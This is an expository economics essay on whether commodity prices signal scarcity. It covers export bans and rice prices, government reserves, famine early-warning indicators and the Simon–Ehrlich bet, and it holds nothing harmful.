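The 45 percent estimate may be too low. On the same figures, domestic prices rose by only about 23 percent on average (0.72 × 2.27 / 1.33 = 1.23), and people eat less in response to domestic prices. If governments had left their trade policies alone, the world price might have needed to rise by only about that much. But the estimate also counts any delay in domestic prices as an effect of policy and assumes that shoppers everywhere respond equally to prices. Martin and Anderson say their figures for developing countries after 2004 are less reliable than the earlier ones. Wright's objection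 to dividing a price spike into percentages applies here as well. There is strong evidence that trade policy had a large effect on rice prices, but only weak evidence on whether it caused half or three-quarters of the rise.

### India's restrictions of 2022–24

India restricted rice exports again in September 2022, and in the summer of 2023 it banned exports of ordinary white rice. The government was worried about food inflation before an election and about a forecast El Niño drought. Food Security Portal's *India lifts export restrictions on rice* (2024) reports that India exported 14.3 million tonnes between September 2023 and August 2024, 7 million fewer than a year earlier. The price of Thai rice averaged $615 a tonne while most of the restrictions were in force, about 20 percent higher than just before they began.

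In 2007–08, traders expected to lose only 3.5 to 4 million tonnes of Indian rice, yet the price tripled. It did not triple in 2023, probably because Thailand and Vietnam kept selling and no large importer bid as the Philippines had in 2007–08.

The drought was milder than feared, Indian stocks grew, and India removed nearly all the restrictions in September and October 2024. World prices quickly returned to their earlier level and then kept falling. Savage, in *Rice prices plunge to 8-year low after record harvests*, reports that Thai rice fell to $372.50 in 2025, its lowest price since 2017. Kumar (2025), in *India's rice policy tweak cooled global prices*, cites a World Trade Organization report that lists India's policy change among the causes. Record harvests also contributed, so the policy change explains only part of the fall. Still, anyone who had read $615 as a forecast of lasting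 shortage would have overestimated the 2025 low by about $240.

The export ban had little detectable benefit for Indian shoppers. Retail prices kept rising through much of 2023, and in late 2024 they were still about 10 percent above their pre-ban level. According to Food Security Portal, much of the shop price covers transport, energy and labour costs, which an export ban does not affect.

### Reserves that run out

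A government that owns a large stock can hold a price down for years. Suppose wheat harvests fall permanently to 80 million tonnes a year, and wheat would otherwise cost $280, but the government has 100 million tonnes in reserve and sells to anyone at $200. People eat 100 million tonnes a year, so the reserve shrinks by 20 million tonnes a year. The price stays at $200, although anyone who knows the size of the harvest can foresee the shortage.

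If merchants can't buy from the reserve, the price jumps to $280 when the reserve runs out. If they can, they buy before then, because a tonne bought at $200 just before the end would soon sell for $280. With storage at $10 a tonne and interest at 5 percent, they buy all 40 million tonnes left in the reserve at the start of the fourth year.

| Year | Price if merchants can't buy the reserve | Price if they can |
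|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | $200 | $200 |
| 4 | $200 | $208 |
| 5 | $200 | $229 |
| 6 | $280 | $250 |
| 7 | $280 | $273 |
| 8 | $280 | $280 |

Salant and Henderson (1978) analyzed this kind of sudden run on gold in *Market Anticipations of Government Policies and the Price of Gold*. The United States and its allies had been selling gold at about $35 an ounce. In March 1968 private buyers bought so much that the governments stopped selling to them, and in August 1971 the US Treasury stopped selling to foreign governments as well. Reason's *A $600 Question* (1983) describes the $35 sales as the equivalent of a worldwide price control and reports that many people expected gold to become cheaper once they ended. The price reached about $850 in January 1980, though high inflation was also pushing people to buy gold.

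Salant and Henderson also showed that a government reserve can affect the price even while the government sells nothing. Suppose gold costs $100, interest is 5 percent, and there is a one in ten chance each year that the Treasury will hold an auction that cuts the price to $80. People will hold gold only if they expect it to be worth $105 on average next year, so the price must reach about $107.80 if no auction takes place (0.9 × 107.8 + 0.1 × 80 = 105). As long as no auction takes place, the price rises by almost 8 percent a year. Part of this rise, which could be mistaken for a sign of growing scarcity, only compensates owners for the risk of a government sale.

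Buying for reserves can also hold a price up. The International Tin Council, a group of producing and consuming countries, bought tin whenever the price fell towards an agreed minimum. The high price encouraged mining in countries outside the agreement, such as Brazil, and led manufacturers to use less tin. In October 1985 the council ran out of money, the London Metal Exchange suspended tin trading, and the price roughly halved over the following months. Until then the surplus had shown up in the council's growing stocks and debts rather than in the price.

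Some government reserves affect prices because traders don't know whether the government will sell them. During the rice crisis of the 1970s, China had net exports of 7.1 million tonnes between 1973 and 1975, compared with 2.8 million from Thailand. In May 2008 it held at least four months' supply of rice, by Slayton and Timmer's estimate, but kept it at home. China now has about half of the world's grain stocks, so the world price depends partly on what traders think its government would do in a crisis.

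### The emergency oil release of 2026

On 11 March 2026 the members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of oil-importing countries, agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil from their emergency reserves, compared with 183 million after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026). The American share was 172 million barrels over about 120 days, or about 1.4 million a day (Fuel Oil News, *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict*, 2026).

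The closure of the Strait of Hormuz had taken about 12 million barrels a day off the market, roughly 12 percent of the world's oil. The whole release could therefore replace about a month of the lost supply. US crude kept rising until early April, though it might have risen further without the release.

Unlike merchants, a government can bring supply forward from the future by releasing a reserve and refilling it later. In the wheat example, where the harvest is 80 million tonnes this year and 100 million next year, the prices are $280 this year and $200 next year. If the government sells 5 million tonnes now and buys them back next year, the prices become $260 and $220. This year's price then makes the shortage look milder than it is, and next year's price is higher although the harvest forecast has not changed. CME Group warns that refilling the oil reserves could raise prices in the same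 way. An analyst would also have to add government stocks to company stocks, because companies' tanks can stay full while the reserve empties.

### Fuel from crops, and idle land

A law that requires fuel companies to use ethanol made from maize takes grain off the food market every year, whatever the harvest. Roberts and Schlenker (2013), in *Identifying Supply and Demand Elasticities of Agricultural Commodities*, estimated the effect of the US requirement on maize, rice, soybeans and wheat combined, measured in calories. They therefore had to estimate how farmers respond to prices. Because farmers' output also affects prices, the researchers used price changes that followed unusually good or bad harvests in the past.

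The ethanol requirement used about 5 percent of the world's calories from these crops and raised food prices by an estimated 30 percent. This implies that a 10 percent price rise makes available only about 1.7 percent of the calories, through extra planting and reduced eating combined. Ethanol production leaves a residue that farmers can feed to animals. If this returns a third of the calories, the loss is 3.3 percent and the estimated price rise drops to 20 percent.

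Economists dispute how much the ethanol requirement raises prices. Hausman, Auffhammer and Berck calculated that moving cropland to maize for ethanol raised the American maize price in 2007 by 24 cents a bushel, less than 10 percent. Their estimate is not directly comparable with Roberts and Schlenker's, because it covers one crop in one year, while Roberts and Schlenker compared a world with the full requirement to one without it. Roberts and Schlenker's larger estimate depends heavily on how much farmers expand production when prices rise, and a stronger response would shrink it.

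India has a similar programme. In early November 2026, Indian rice exporters blamed it for part of the rise in the price of broken rice, the cracked grains that distilleries and poultry farms buy. The wholesale price had risen 5.3 percent in just over three weeks, after a record harvest of 154 million tonnes, according to webindia123's *Broken rice exports under threat as global prices cross USD 360* (2026).

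Governments that pay farmers to leave fields idle also raise prices without a crop failure. In the earlier wheat market, a program that cuts the harvest from 100 to 95 million tonnes raises the price from $200 to $220, just as a fuel requirement of 5 million tonnes would. Both make food harder to get now, but a government can reverse either within a season or two. A high price caused by such a policy is weak evidence about how much food the land could produce.

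### Guessing what a ministry will do

Traders try to forecast policy as well as harvests. In the three-country example, suppose everyone puts the chance that A will ban exports next season at one in three. The expected price outside A is then $260 (two-thirds of $240 plus a third of $300), and inside A it is $200. Foreign buyers pay $20 more than they would without the threat, though nobody expects the world to have less wheat.

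Indian rice was in this position in November 2026. Rainfall had been almost 13 percent below normal, and industry officials expected the first fall in production in a decade. Reuters' *India doubles rice sale target as price concerns loom* (2026) reported that the government doubled its target for sales from public stocks to 5 million tonnes and let five southern states limit how much rice traders could hold. Such limits keep today's price down by reducing storage. In the original wheat example, a ban on all storage would have lowered today's price from $229 to $200 and raised next year's from $251 to $280.

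The price of a common grade of Indian rice rose by 17 percent in a month. The government was considering a 30 percent export duty or a temporary ban, according to the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi. The exporters' federation thought immediate restrictions unlikely, but it advised its members to make foreign buyers pay any new duty, avoid building up large stocks and be careful with long fixed-price contracts (Free Press Journal's *India’s Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*). Thai rice averaged $482 a tonne in September, 29 percent more than a year earlier, and a Thai official said that the Philippines and Malaysia were stocking up because of El Niño and concerns about food security (Xinhua's *Thailand's rice exports fall 19 pct in first 9 months* (2026)).

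Comparing domestic and world prices can help separate fear of an export ban from fear of a bad harvest. An expected ban should lower the price at home and raise it abroad, while an expected bad harvest should raise both. Rice became more expensive both in India and on the world market that autumn, which suggests fear of a bad harvest. The test is imperfect, because exporters who expect a duty may rush to buy and ship rice before it starts, which raises the domestic price for a few weeks.

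## Can food prices warn of hunger?

The countries that stocked up on Thai rice in the autumn of 2026 pushed up its price because they could pay for it. A farmer buying grain for chickens also affects grain prices, but a hungry family with no money to buy food does not.

### Hunger at a steady price

Suppose a farm labourer earns $2 a day and the family needs 2.5 kilograms of rice a day. At 50 cents a kilogram, they have 75 cents left after buying the rice. Then a flood covers the fields, and the labourer finds work on only two days in five. Average earnings fall to 80 cents a day, which buys 1.6 kilograms. The family goes hungry even though the shops are full and rice still costs 50 cents.

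If enough labourers lose their work, the local price of rice can fall below the price elsewhere by more than the cost of transport. Merchants can then even profit by taking rice out of the district.

| | Price per kilogram | Average daily earnings | Rice a day's earnings buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | $0.50 | $2.00 | 4.0 kg |
| Work dries up | $0.50 | $0.80 | 1.6 kg |
| Price doubles | $1.00 | $2.00 | 2.0 kg |
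| Price doubles and pay rises | $1.00 | $3.20 | 3.2 kg |

Someone who watched only the price would miss the hunger when work becomes scarce, and would raise a false alarm when pay rises along with the price. The last column avoids both mistakes by showing what aid workers call the terms of trade, meaning how much food a day's work, or a goat, will buy. CLiMIS South Sudan's *Key Indicators and Thresholds for Early Action*, from a market information service, tracks both price and terms of trade. Its most serious warning levels are a price 10 percent above average and terms of trade more than 10 percent below.

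### Bengal in 1943

In the economist Amartya Sen's general theory of famine, people starve when they can no longer legally obtain enough food by growing it, earning wages, selling what they own or receiving benefits. This can happen even if the total food supply has not fallen. Sen called the food that people can obtain in these ways their entitlement.

Sen's best-known example was the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed about two million people. Ó Gráda's *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (2010) summarizes his argument that Bengal had enough food for everyone, but wartime speculation turned a small shortfall into a disastrous drop in the rice on sale. The war also changed who could buy food. Up to a million workers in Calcutta, many of them making war supplies, were given priority for food. On the coast, officials destroyed boats that could carry ten or more people, to keep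 them from a Japanese invasion force, and many fishermen and boatmen lost their livelihoods.

Ó Gráda disagrees that Bengal had enough food. Officials at the time also blamed hoarders. In June 1943, local committees and 30,000 temporary workers searched the countryside for hoarded food and found a little over 300,000 tons, almost all of which the Bengal government said was needed locally. In August, 2,850 officers inspected 250,000 households and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah in two days and found about a month's supply. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 involved rice.

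Prices after the famine are also evidence against large hoards. Merchants would have had to sell them off after the good harvest at the end of 1943, which would have pushed prices down, but in early 1944 the real price of rice was still about the same as two years earlier.

Nobody knows how large Bengal's food shortfall was. In February 1943 a Bengal minister put the harvest at 6.9 million tons and the need at 9.3 million, while a leading merchant thought the gap was only about 1 million. Even a normal harvest provided less than 2,000 calories a day for each adult man or the equivalent, so there was little to spare. The government in Delhi had planned for Bengal to receive 370,000 tons of rice from the rest of India in a year, but only 44,000 arrived in the first seven months. Ó Gráda mainly blames British war priorities, because the cabinet in London would not divert enough ships to carry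 grain.

Bowbrick, an economist and long-standing critic of Sen, argues that speculators can almost never cause a famine when there is enough food. In his example, a country needs 100 units of rice and has 110, and famine begins when people eat only 80. Merchants would have to take 30 units off the market and buy perhaps 10 more to sell at a profit. They normally handle 6 units, and their buying would raise the price by half or more, so they would need about ten times their usual money (40 / 6 × 1.5). The result depends on the initial surplus, and Bengal had hardly any, so much less hoarding would have done serious harm there.

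The disagreement matters because the two diagnoses call for different responses. A government can find and hand out food that merchants are hiding, but if food is short, searching for hoards wastes months in which ships could have brought grain. Bowbrick thinks seizing merchants' stocks in a real shortage kills more people than doing nothing, because nobody then saves grain for the end of the season.

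Sen's argument is stronger as an explanation of who starved, since even a real shortage can kill mainly people who have to buy their food. The harvest fell most in western Bengal, but nearly two-thirds of the extra deaths were in the east, where most districts did not grow enough rice to feed themselves even in normal years. Ó Gráda found that the size of the fall in farm output did not explain the rise in deaths across 24 districts.

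The price of rice gave an early warning of famine, doubling in Calcutta between November 1942 and April 1943, about three months before the classic signs of famine were widespread. Officials blamed the rise on hoarding, and at the end of July the cabinet in London still denied that India was physically short of grain. Prices were a much worse guide to where people would die, because the rise in each district's rice price up to mid-1943 did not account for the differences in deaths. Ó Gráda suggests that the price gaps between districts opened later. That autumn a maund of rice (about 37 kilograms) cost 40 rupees on the black market in Calcutta and as much as 80 in parts of the east. The legal maximum was 30, so anyone relying on official prices would have missed most of this.

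### World prices and local hunger

The FAO's food price index averaged 132.0 points in November 2026, 5.4 percent higher than a year earlier but 17.6 percent below its March 2022 peak.

Hunger has not fallen with the index. UN Geneva's *Two-thirds of global hunger concentrated in 10 conflict-hit countries* (2026) reports that 266 million people in 47 countries faced high levels of acute food insecurity in 2025. That is almost a quarter of the population covered, a share that has nearly doubled since 2016. These counts use the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a five-phase scale on which 3 is crisis, 4 emergency and 5 catastrophe. According to the Food Security Portal, about 39 million people were in phase 4 and 1.4 million in phase 5.

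The total was lower than the year before only because data were missing. UNHCR's *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen* (2026) reports that 18 countries and territories had no comparable figures. Three of them, including Ethiopia, together had more than 27 million hungry people in 2024.

In 2025 experts confirmed famine in Gaza and in parts of Sudan, the first time the yearly report on food crises had recorded two separate famines in one year. War had cut both places off from the world market, so cheap grain abroad did little to help people there. Their hunger could also have little effect on the world price. *Risk of Famine persists* (2026), a news release from the UN's World Food Programme and two other agencies, reported that in May 2026 nearly 19.5 million people in Sudan, two in every five, were in phase 3 or worse. If each of them normally ate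 150 kilograms of grain a year and stopped buying it altogether, world cereal use would fall by about 2.9 million tonnes, or 0.1 percent.

World prices and local conditions can also diverge in this way without a war. In November 2026, while the world maize price was falling sharply, the UN agencies added southern Africa to their list of places where hunger was about to get much worse, because El Niño threatened the coming harvest. FAO's *El Niño adds new hunger hotspots* projects that up to 3 million people in Zimbabwe and 2.6 million in Malawi will face high levels of acute food insecurity by March 2027. In the dry zone of Central America, many areas had already lost more than 75 percent of their first crop. A farmer in Guatemala who has lost the crop has no income from it to buy American maize, however cheap it is. A weak currency, transport costs or an exporter's ban can also keep local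 prices high when the world price is low.

The list had 16 hotspots in all, up from 13 in June, and conflict was a main cause of hunger in 12 of them. Funding for food aid in the five worst hotspots fell from $5.1 billion in 2022 to $2.0 billion in 2025. Even if food cost 17.6 percent less, the 2025 sum would buy less than half as much. Aid works partly by giving people the means to buy food, so a cut in aid can cause hunger in the same way as a fall in wages.

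### The World Food Programme's price alert

Local prices are more useful than world prices, and aid agencies have built warning systems on them. The World Food Programme (WFP) described its method in WFP's *Calculation and Use of the Alert for Price Spikes (ALPS) Indicator* (2014). For each market and food, a computer fits a straight line through the monthly prices, with a separate adjustment for each month of the year to allow for the usual seasonal pattern. This gives a normal price for every month. Then

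alert value = (actual price − normal price) / typical error,

where the typical error is the standard deviation of the gaps between actual and normal prices.

Suppose the normal price of millet in May is 200 francs a kilogram and the typical error is 30 francs. If millet costs 245 francs, the alert value is 45 / 30 = 1.5.

| Alert value | Label | Millet price in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Normal | Under 207.5 francs |
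| 0.25 to 1 | Stress | 207.5 to 230 francs |
| 1 to 2 | Alert | 230 to 260 francs |
| 2 or more | Crisis | 260 francs or more |

The low thresholds produce many warnings. If the gaps followed a bell curve, an ordinary market would be in stress or worse in 40 percent of months, in alert or worse in 16 percent, and in crisis in about 2 percent. These figures are rough because real food prices have more extreme spikes than a bell curve, but a single month of "stress" means little.

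WFP tried the method on millet prices from 1994 to 2012 in Maradi, one of the main grain markets in Niger. It found price crises in 1998, 2005 and 2012. They typically began with stress during the September to December harvest, moved to alert between January and April, and reached crisis level from about May, when families' own grain was running out. A warning at harvest time would have given aid agencies several months to prepare.

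WFP compared the alerts with its own emergency operations in Niger, as a rough record of when people there had needed help. The match is loose, since WFP cites operations in 2002 and 2006 that followed alerts in 2000–01 and 2004–05 but were a year or more away from any of the three price crises. The comparison is also partly circular, because high prices may be one reason WFP starts an operation. WFP does not say how many alerts were followed by no emergency, so readers cannot calculate a false-alarm rate.

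The test also used hindsight, because it took the normal price for 1998 from a line fitted to prices up to 2012. In live use, a long crisis raises the line, so alerts become weaker the longer people pay high prices.

WRI, an environmental research institute, points out that the alert also doesn't adjust for general inflation and assumes that the trend stays the same. If a currency collapses and all prices triple, the alert will show a crisis in every market. Whether people are hungrier depends on whether their wages have tripled too, and the alert doesn't include wages.

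### The FAO's indicator of price anomalies

The FAO uses real prices instead, and looks at how fast they are rising. FAO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) sets out the calculation for maize, wheat, rice, sorghum and millet. It starts with the average monthly growth in the price over the past three months and over the past twelve:

monthly growth = (price now / earlier price)^(1 / number of months) − 1.

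Each growth rate is then compared with what is usual for that time of year, by subtracting the average of earlier years and dividing by the standard deviation. The final value is

0.4 × three-month result + 0.6 × twelve-month result.

A value from 0.5 to 1 counts as moderately high and a value of 1 or more as abnormally high.

For example, suppose maize cost 100 a year ago, 110 three months ago and 127 now, adjusted for inflation. The price has grown 4.9 percent a month over three months and 2.0 percent a month over the year. If three-month growth at this time of year averages 0.9 percent a month with a standard deviation of 4, the current rate is (4.9 − 0.9) / 4 = 1 standard deviation above average. If twelve-month growth averages zero with a standard deviation of 1, the current rate is 2 standard deviations above average. The indicator is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6, which is abnormally high.

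Suppose maize then stays at 127 for another year. Both growth rates drop to zero and the indicator returns to about normal, although maize still costs 27 percent more than before the rise. WFP's alert would probably still show a problem, because it measures how high the price is rather than how fast it is rising.

Adjusting for inflation also understates food price rises in poor countries, where food makes up much of the consumer price index. If food is half of the index and its price rises by 40 percent while other prices stay the same, the index rises by 20 percent and the real price of food by only about 17 percent (1.4 / 1.2 = 1.167). The understatement is proportionally greatest where families spend the largest share of their money on food. The FAO acknowledges this problem and calls the indicator "just a guide".

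The FAO set its indicator's threshold at one standard deviation to reduce the chance of missing an important event, at the risk of more false alarms. It doesn't report how many events the indicator misses or how many false alarms it raises. The cereal version is available for only about two-fifths of countries, because the calculation needs at least five years of nearly unbroken monthly prices. A country at war may have neither a steady market nor anyone to record its prices.

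### Adding conflict, weather and news

The World Food Programme (WFP) has a tool that forecasts local food prices from their past movements and seasonal patterns. It helps staff plan cash payments and local purchases, though WFP warns that such forecasts are prone to error. Forecasting hunger takes more than prices, because an army can block a road used to deliver food without any earlier change in the price of grain.

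*Predicting Food Crises* (Andrée and colleagues, 2020), a World Bank paper, presents a statistical model that uses staple food prices and records of conflict, rainfall and vegetation to predict which districts will fall into crisis. The model's predictions compared well with experts' outlooks, especially for dates further ahead.

In *Predicting food insecurity crises using news streams*, Balashankar, Subramanian and Fraiberger (2023) searched 11.2 million news articles for warning signs of food crises and tested them on districts in 21 countries between 2009 and 2020. Adding these signs to measures such as food prices substantially improved predictions up to 12 months ahead, which suggests that prices did not already reflect everything journalists could see.

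Neither result shows how much prices contribute to the forecast. Measuring this would require running the same model with and without price data, and the answer probably differs between a drought, when traders can see the shortage coming, and a siege. Such models are also trained on past assessments of hunger, which are becoming rarer. Conor Elliott of the FAO told Reuters that aid cuts were undermining the collection of data needed to measure the crisis (Schoenthaler, 2026, *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase*).

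## What does a century of real prices show?

Hunger warning systems forecast a few months ahead, and few people trade futures for delivery more than a year or two away. To judge whether metals or food are getting harder to obtain over a lifetime, people usually study how real prices and production costs have changed since the nineteenth century. These records do not depend on what traders foresaw, since they also reflect wars, inventions and discoveries that surprised everyone.

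### Less work for each tonne

In the 1950s, many American officials and scientists assumed that natural resources were becoming scarcer. The economist Harold Barnett objected that nobody had tested this. If good land and rich ores were running short, farmers and miners should have needed more and more labour for each tonne. But *The Measurement of Change in Natural Resource Economic Scarcity* (Barnett, 1961) reported that the share of American workers in farming, mining and similar industries had fallen from about 56 percent in 1880 to 14 percent in 1955.

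Barnett and Chandler Morse published the full study, *Scarcity and Growth*, in 1963. They calculated how much labour and capital Americans used per unit of output between 1870 and 1957. The population grew fourfold and mineral use fortyfold in that time, so physical depletion had a good chance to raise costs. Krautkraemer's *Economics of Natural Resource Scarcity* (2005) reprints their results as index numbers, with 1929 as 100.

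| | Labour per unit, 1870–1900 | Labour per unit, 1957 | Labour and capital per unit, 1870–1900 | Labour and capital per unit, 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | 151 | 53 | 132 | 66 |
| Minerals | 285 | 45 | 211 | 47 |
| Sawlogs | 59 | 90 | n/a | n/a |
| Rest of the economy | 162 | 69 | 136 | 68 |

A unit of farm output took about a third as much labour in 1957 as in the late nineteenth century, and a unit of minerals took about a sixth as much. The cost of commercial fishing also fell. Forestry was the exception, as a sawlog took about 50% more labour in 1957 than in the late nineteenth century, though all of the increase came before 1920.

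Costs fell in the rest of the economy too, so Barnett and Morse also compared these industries with it. Minerals also became much cheaper to produce by this standard. Farming only kept pace when they counted both labour and capital.

They did not count energy, and some of the saving in labour came from using more fuel. Krautkraemer notes that mining output per unit of energy rose until the mid-1950s and then fell to half of its peak. Costs also leave out demand. If demand for copper grows faster than miners can cut costs, copper becomes more expensive even though each tonne takes less work. Economists therefore generally prefer price as a measure of scarcity, and the best-known argument about resources was about prices.

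### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

Simon offered to bet that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run, and let Paul Ehrlich choose the materials and the period. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the period from September 1980 to September 1990. The bet covered $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more in 1990, after adjustment for consumer price inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would pay it.

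In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, so the metals that had cost $1,000 had fallen 58 percent, to about $424 in 1980 dollars. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) compares yearly average prices instead and finds that tin and tungsten fell by more than 60 percent, copper by around 20 percent, and nickel and chromium only slightly. On those prices, Ehrlich would have owed much less. Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, put the real fall at 36 percent, or $360, probably because they also used yearly averages.

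Simon was lucky with the dates of the bet. Commodity prices were at a cyclical high in the late 1970s, as The Economist noted. If the bet had ended in 1989, nickel and chromium would have been more expensive than in 1980. Part of Simon's gain on tin came from the 1985 collapse of the International Tin Council. Wellmer and Kürsten (1992) found that the council's agreements had kept the real price of tin up.

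### Replaying the bet

Several economists have asked who would have won the bet in other years. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) imagined buying the same basket in every year from 1900 and compared its real price with the price ten years later. Ehrlich would have won most of these bets, and the decade of the real bet was among the 15 worst of the 98 for him. Pooley and Tupy, whose paper HumanProgress republished, measured the price in hours of work and found that Simon would have won a small majority. Our World in Data scored each metal separately, one decade after another, and found about an even split.

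| Replay | Price relative to | Bets | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 98 ten-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich, 61% |
| Kiel and colleagues | Consumer prices | 83 25-year periods, 1900–2007 | Ehrlich, 59% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hourly pay | 110 ten-year periods, 1900–2019 | Simon, 54% |
| Pooley and Tupy | Hourly pay | The 73 periods left without war years | Simon, 70% |
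| Our World in Data | Consumer prices | Each metal, decade by decade since 1900 | About even |

The choice of deflator explains much of the disagreement. Between 1900 and 2019 the money price of the basket rose about thirtyfold, and so did American consumer prices, so the basket's price relative to other goods stayed about the same. The hourly pay of blue-collar workers rose about 236-fold, so the working time needed to buy the basket fell by 87 percent. The metals would not have become more affordable for someone whose pay had only kept up with consumer prices.

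A fall of 87 percent over 119 years averages only about 16 percent a decade. Metal prices often move by more than that within a few years, which is why Simon wins only slightly more than half of the ten-year bets even when the metals are getting steadily cheaper relative to wages.

Pooley and Tupy left out war years because the original contract was void if the United States was at war when the bet ended. But they counted the War on Terror as a war, and it overlapped with the Chinese building boom that made metals expensive, so their rule probably removes some of Ehrlich's wins that had little to do with war.

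The winner also depends on how the bet is scored. If four of the metals became 25 percent cheaper and the fifth tripled in price, Ehrlich would lose $50 on each of the four and gain $400 on the fifth, winning the bet by $200. If each metal were scored separately, Simon would win four of the five.

Ehrlich can also gain on average when real prices end where they began. If a metal's real price halves in one decade and doubles in the next, Ehrlich would lose $500 and then win $1,000 on a $1,000 stake in each decade. His average gain of 10.5 percent per bet in Kiel's data is therefore weak evidence of a rising trend.

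I also put little weight on the difference between 61 and 50 percent. The 98 periods overlap and cover only about ten separate decades. In ten tosses, a fair coin lands heads six or more times 38 percent of the time.

In *Better lucky than good*, Emmett and Grabowski (2022) analysed the bet as a financial trade, with Simon as a short seller, someone who sells a good without owning it and gains if its price falls before they have to buy it. They examined the choice of metals, the amounts and the period, using what each man could have known in 1980. They concluded that Ehrlich should have won more often than not with a carefully chosen portfolio.

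The terms of the bet probably favoured Ehrlich, because he paid no storage or interest. Simon's original challenge was to buy minerals and sell them later, which would have cost more. Kiel and colleagues found an average gain of 10.5 percent over ten years, or about 1 percent a year, so a merchant who had stored the metals would probably have lost money after paying for a warehouse and giving up interest. Ehrlich's wins in the replays are therefore poor evidence that the market failed to foresee a shortage.

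### Forty commodities since 1850

Five metals are a small sample, and they include no food or fuel. Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, collected the prices of 40 commodities from as early as 1850 to 2015, adjusted for American consumer prices. Grains and other crops such as cocoa and sugar became cheaper throughout the twentieth century, while oil, natural gas and precious metals became more expensive. Among the other metals, iron ore, lead and aluminium became cheaper, and copper and nickel have trended upwards since 1950.

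Krautkraemer's figures for a shorter period also show falling food prices. The real prices of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat all fell by about half between 1960 and 1995. Farmers had learned to grow much more on each field, and American maize yields tripled between 1950 and 1984. Wood prices had no clear trend, though Malaysian logs became 39 percent more expensive.

An average of such different histories depends on how much weight each commodity gets, for example when the real price of oil triples and the real price of wheat halves.

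| Share of oil in the basket | Share of wheat | Change in the average real price |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | +75% |
| 20% | 80% | None |
| 10% | 90% | −25% |

The same thing happens with real data. The first column below comes from *From boom to bust* (Jacks, 2024), which weights each commodity by the value of its production in 1975. The second comes from an earlier calculation by Jacks that uses production values from 2011.

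| Change in real prices since | 1975 weights, up to 2023 | 2011 weights, up to the early 2010s |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | +41% | +245% |
| 1950 | +47% | +178% |
| 1975 | +16% | +39% |

The 2011 weights give the most importance to goods that had become expensive by then, especially oil. The second column also ends close to 2010, when prices were at a peak. Jacks prefers the 1975 weights as a compromise, and even with those, real prices have risen slightly.

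Cashin and McDermott had found the opposite, a fall of about 1 percent a year since the middle of the nineteenth century, enough to cut a price by almost two-thirds in a hundred years. Jacks explains that they used only 18 commodities, all metals or crops such as cocoa, with no oil or grain, and weighted them by imports.

The start date can also reverse the result. In Krautkraemer's table, the real price of tin more than doubled between 1960 and 1980, then fell by 74 percent by 1990, leaving it 43 percent below its 1960 level. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, calculates that Simon would have been clearly ahead for the first 99 years of a bet made in 1900. By 2024, only two of the four metals in Jacks's data, copper and nickel, were still cheaper than in 1900.

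### Booms that last longer than a bet

Prices can stay far from their trend for a long time. Jacks identified 91 complete price cycles, most of which took 10 to 20 years to reach their peak. A ten-year bet can therefore fall entirely within the rising or the falling half of a single cycle.

Stuermer's *150 Years of Boom and Bust* (2014) studies what caused the swings in copper, lead, tin and zinc prices from 1840 to 2010. He used a statistical model to separate the effects of unexpected changes in world economic growth, unexpected changes in each metal's supply, and other changes in demand, mainly for stocks. Economic growth was the main cause of the big booms, as first Britain, Germany and the United States, then Japan, and then China built factories and cities. Such booms affected prices for up to 15 years. Supply losses had a clear effect only on copper and tin prices, and for five years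 at most.

After each boom, prices returned to a trend that was level or falling. Stuermer got the same result with British and American prices and with different deflators. His study leaves out oil, gas and precious metals, so it does not contradict Jacks's finding of a small overall rise.

### Crops against manufactured goods

In 1950 the economists Raúl Prebisch and Hans Singer separately argued that farm goods and raw materials lose value relative to manufactured goods over the long run. Countries that export them would then have to sell more each year to buy the same machines. Jacks's data support their claim about prices for most crops but not for oil or precious metals, and his results hardly changed when he used manufacturing prices as the deflator.

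Part of the measured fall in real prices may come from overstated inflation. A tonne of wheat is much the same as it was in 1900, but a tractor or a refrigerator is far better. Inflation figures that do not fully account for such improvements are too high, which makes later real prices look too low. Overstating inflation by half a percentage point a year adds up to 65 percent over a century, so a crop whose real price had not changed would seem 39 percent cheaper.

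When the real price of wheat halves, wheat becomes less scarce for a family that buys bread, but a farmer has to grow twice as much to earn the same real income. Farmers who cannot raise their yields become poorer even though food is more plentiful.

### Simon's two ways of forecasting

Simon used prices in two ways that are hard to combine. In the storage argument, today's price already reflects what traders know about future scarcity. But in *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, he forecast by extending the past trend. He advised doing this if the trend has an explanation and there is no convincing reason for the future to differ from the past.

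The long fall in the price of copper relative to wages is public knowledge. If today's price already reflects everything traders know, projecting that fall should not improve the forecast. Simon would then have had no more reason to bet on cheaper metals than on more expensive ones.

The storage condition resolves part of the conflict, because merchants can store copper for later but cannot bring future copper forward. If copper costs $10,000 a tonne and everybody knows that a new refining method will lower the price to $8,000 in ten years, a factory that needs copper now still has to pay a high price.

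In that case the trend adds information to the spot price, which overstates future scarcity. The trend should add nothing to a futures price for the same date, which would already be close to $8,000. Simon's claim that the current price is the best measure of future scarcity is therefore too strong when people expect a good to become cheaper.

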